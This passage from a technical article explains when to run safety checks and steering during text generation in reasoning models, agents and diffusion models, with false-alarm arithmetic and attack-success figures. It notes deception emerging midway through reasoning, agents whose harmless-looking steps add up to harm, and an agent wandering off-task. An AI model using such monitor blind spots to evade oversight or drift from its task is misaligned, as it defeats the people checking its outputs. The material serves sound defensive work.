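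The full test runs the same prompts with and without the schedule, lets every reply finish, and compares the share of unwanted outcomes, the share of safe replies that the schedule changed, the unwanted text that users would have seen, the waiting time and the compute. It should include long replies, since false alarms accumulate with length, and a control that intervenes at the same positions in unrelated replies. A trial that records alarms on real traffic without intervening can then measure the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 0.05 per cent, estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 200,000 replies.

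### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model may settle the outcome before it begins its visible reply. In Merrill and Srivastava's experiments, the first sharp turn towards deception came on average more than halfway through the reasoning. A developer therefore has to resample from positions in the reasoning as well as in the reply. If resampling starts at the first visible word, the outcome may already look settled there, and steering from that point will seem weak for no apparent reason.

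Checks are less reliable during reasoning. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes reasoning text as informal, unstructured and long, and treats moderating it as a separate problem. A model may also discuss a harmful request at length in order to refuse it. Length alone makes false alarms more likely. If 20,000 tokens of reasoning were checked every 100 tokens, and each check had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 18 per cent of safe cases would produce at least one.

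Hidden reasoning gives the system time to wait for more evidence, because unwanted text there does no direct harm if nobody reads it. A sensible schedule responds to alarms during the reasoning by steering or calling a better classifier, and decides whether to stop at the end of the reasoning, before the first visible word. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), which scores every token of the prompt, the reasoning and the reply, similarly suggests tightening the threshold as the final reply approaches. Checks have to continue during the reply, because safe reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer. A developer who can't read the reasoning can check only the reply, and should expect many outcomes to be settled before it begins.

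### Agents and actions that can't be undone

An agent is a model that acts by writing commands for other software to run, such as commands to send an email or delete a file. A harmful command does nothing until the software runs it, so the last chance to stop it is after the model finishes writing it and before the software runs it. The system should hold the complete command at that point and check it together with the request and the earlier steps.

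Tying checks to actions also reduces false alarms. A long task might take 200,000 tokens. If each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, checking every 100 tokens would wrongly interrupt 86 per cent of such tasks, while checking only 20 irreversible commands would wrongly interrupt 2 per cent. With so few checks, each can be slower and more thorough, and a person can review the most serious commands.

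Rewinding is much less useful after the agent has acted. If the agent has sent an email, deleting the last ten tokens may remove the command from its context, but the recipient still has the email, and the agent may send it again without a record of the first one. Stopping can also do damage if it leaves a database half changed or a payment made but the order not placed. The schedule therefore needs a list of irreversible commands and a safe state to return to after an alarm.

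This approach fails when the list is incomplete or when harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful result. The first problem appears in the logs as an irreversible change with no check before it. The second appears when every command passes on its own but a reviewer of the whole task objects. Occasional checks on the agent's overall progress can catch such cases. They can also catch agents that wander off their task, like the one that stopped coding to look at pictures of Yellowstone.

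### Models that refine a whole text in steps

Diffusion language models need a different kind of schedule because they don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them over many steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. An intervention on such a model is early if it happens after only a few steps, wherever in the text it acts.

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) combines steering with a detector. When the detector flags a text as unsafe, the software blanks the first block of the reply and most of the prompt, and the model fills them in again under steering. Against one type of attack, 59.3 per cent of attempts succeeded when detection ran a quarter of the way through generation, and 76 per cent when it ran at the end. Delaying detection to the three-quarter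 mark was enough to produce most of that increase. Harmful content tends to persist once written. In successful attacks, 80 per cent of the risky tokens still looked risky 32 steps later.

Checking after every block instead of only the first lowered the attack success rate slightly, from 59.3 to 52.6 per cent, but roughly doubled the compute added by the defence, from 19.5 to 39.4 per cent. Refusals of safe prompts stayed at about 15 per cent, possibly because the checks tend to make errors on the same prompts. Another possible reason is that a false alarm leads to a rewrite, which may still answer the question.

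Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, measured when an intervention can stop. They studied classifier-free guidance, which computes the model's scores with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between them. Starting from the same partly filled text, they estimated the chance of success with guidance on all remaining steps and with guidance on none of them. The difference is the value of continuing guidance. They also showed that, for a weak push, the gain from one guided step is proportional to the covariance between the push on each possible next state and that state's chance of success without guidance. This is the small-push version of the leverage formula, with partly filled texts in place of single tokens.

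The tasks were ordinary, such as including given keywords, keeping to a length or writing with a given sentiment. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues found the earliest point after which guidance could be switched off with almost no loss of success. Stopping there lowered success by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the 13 tasks, compared with full guidance. In the keyword, length and sentiment tasks, 55 to 78 per cent of positions were still blank at the median stopping point. On the sentiment task, stopping early raised success from 66.6 to 70.8 per cent.

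The point at which guidance could stop varied greatly between prompts. Stopping each prompt at its own point beat the best single stopping time by 9.5 to 13.4 percentage points, though some prompts never reached such a point before generation ended. Finding the point takes many trial completions per prompt, so a deployed system has to predict it or stop later than necessary. In another test, where the model filled several positions per step, stopping at a later fixed time succeeded more often than stopping at each prompt's measured point, but required more guided steps. A developer who is unsure when to stop should keep the guidance on for longer.

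When a text had gone wrong, blanking some of the filled positions and resuming guidance raised the recovery rate by 15 to 18 percentage points at the earlier of two restart points. Choosing the positions by a computationally intensive estimate of their effect worked about as well as choosing them by the model's confidence. Safety may behave differently from keywords and sentiment, but Lee and colleagues' method also depends on being able to revise text the model has already written.
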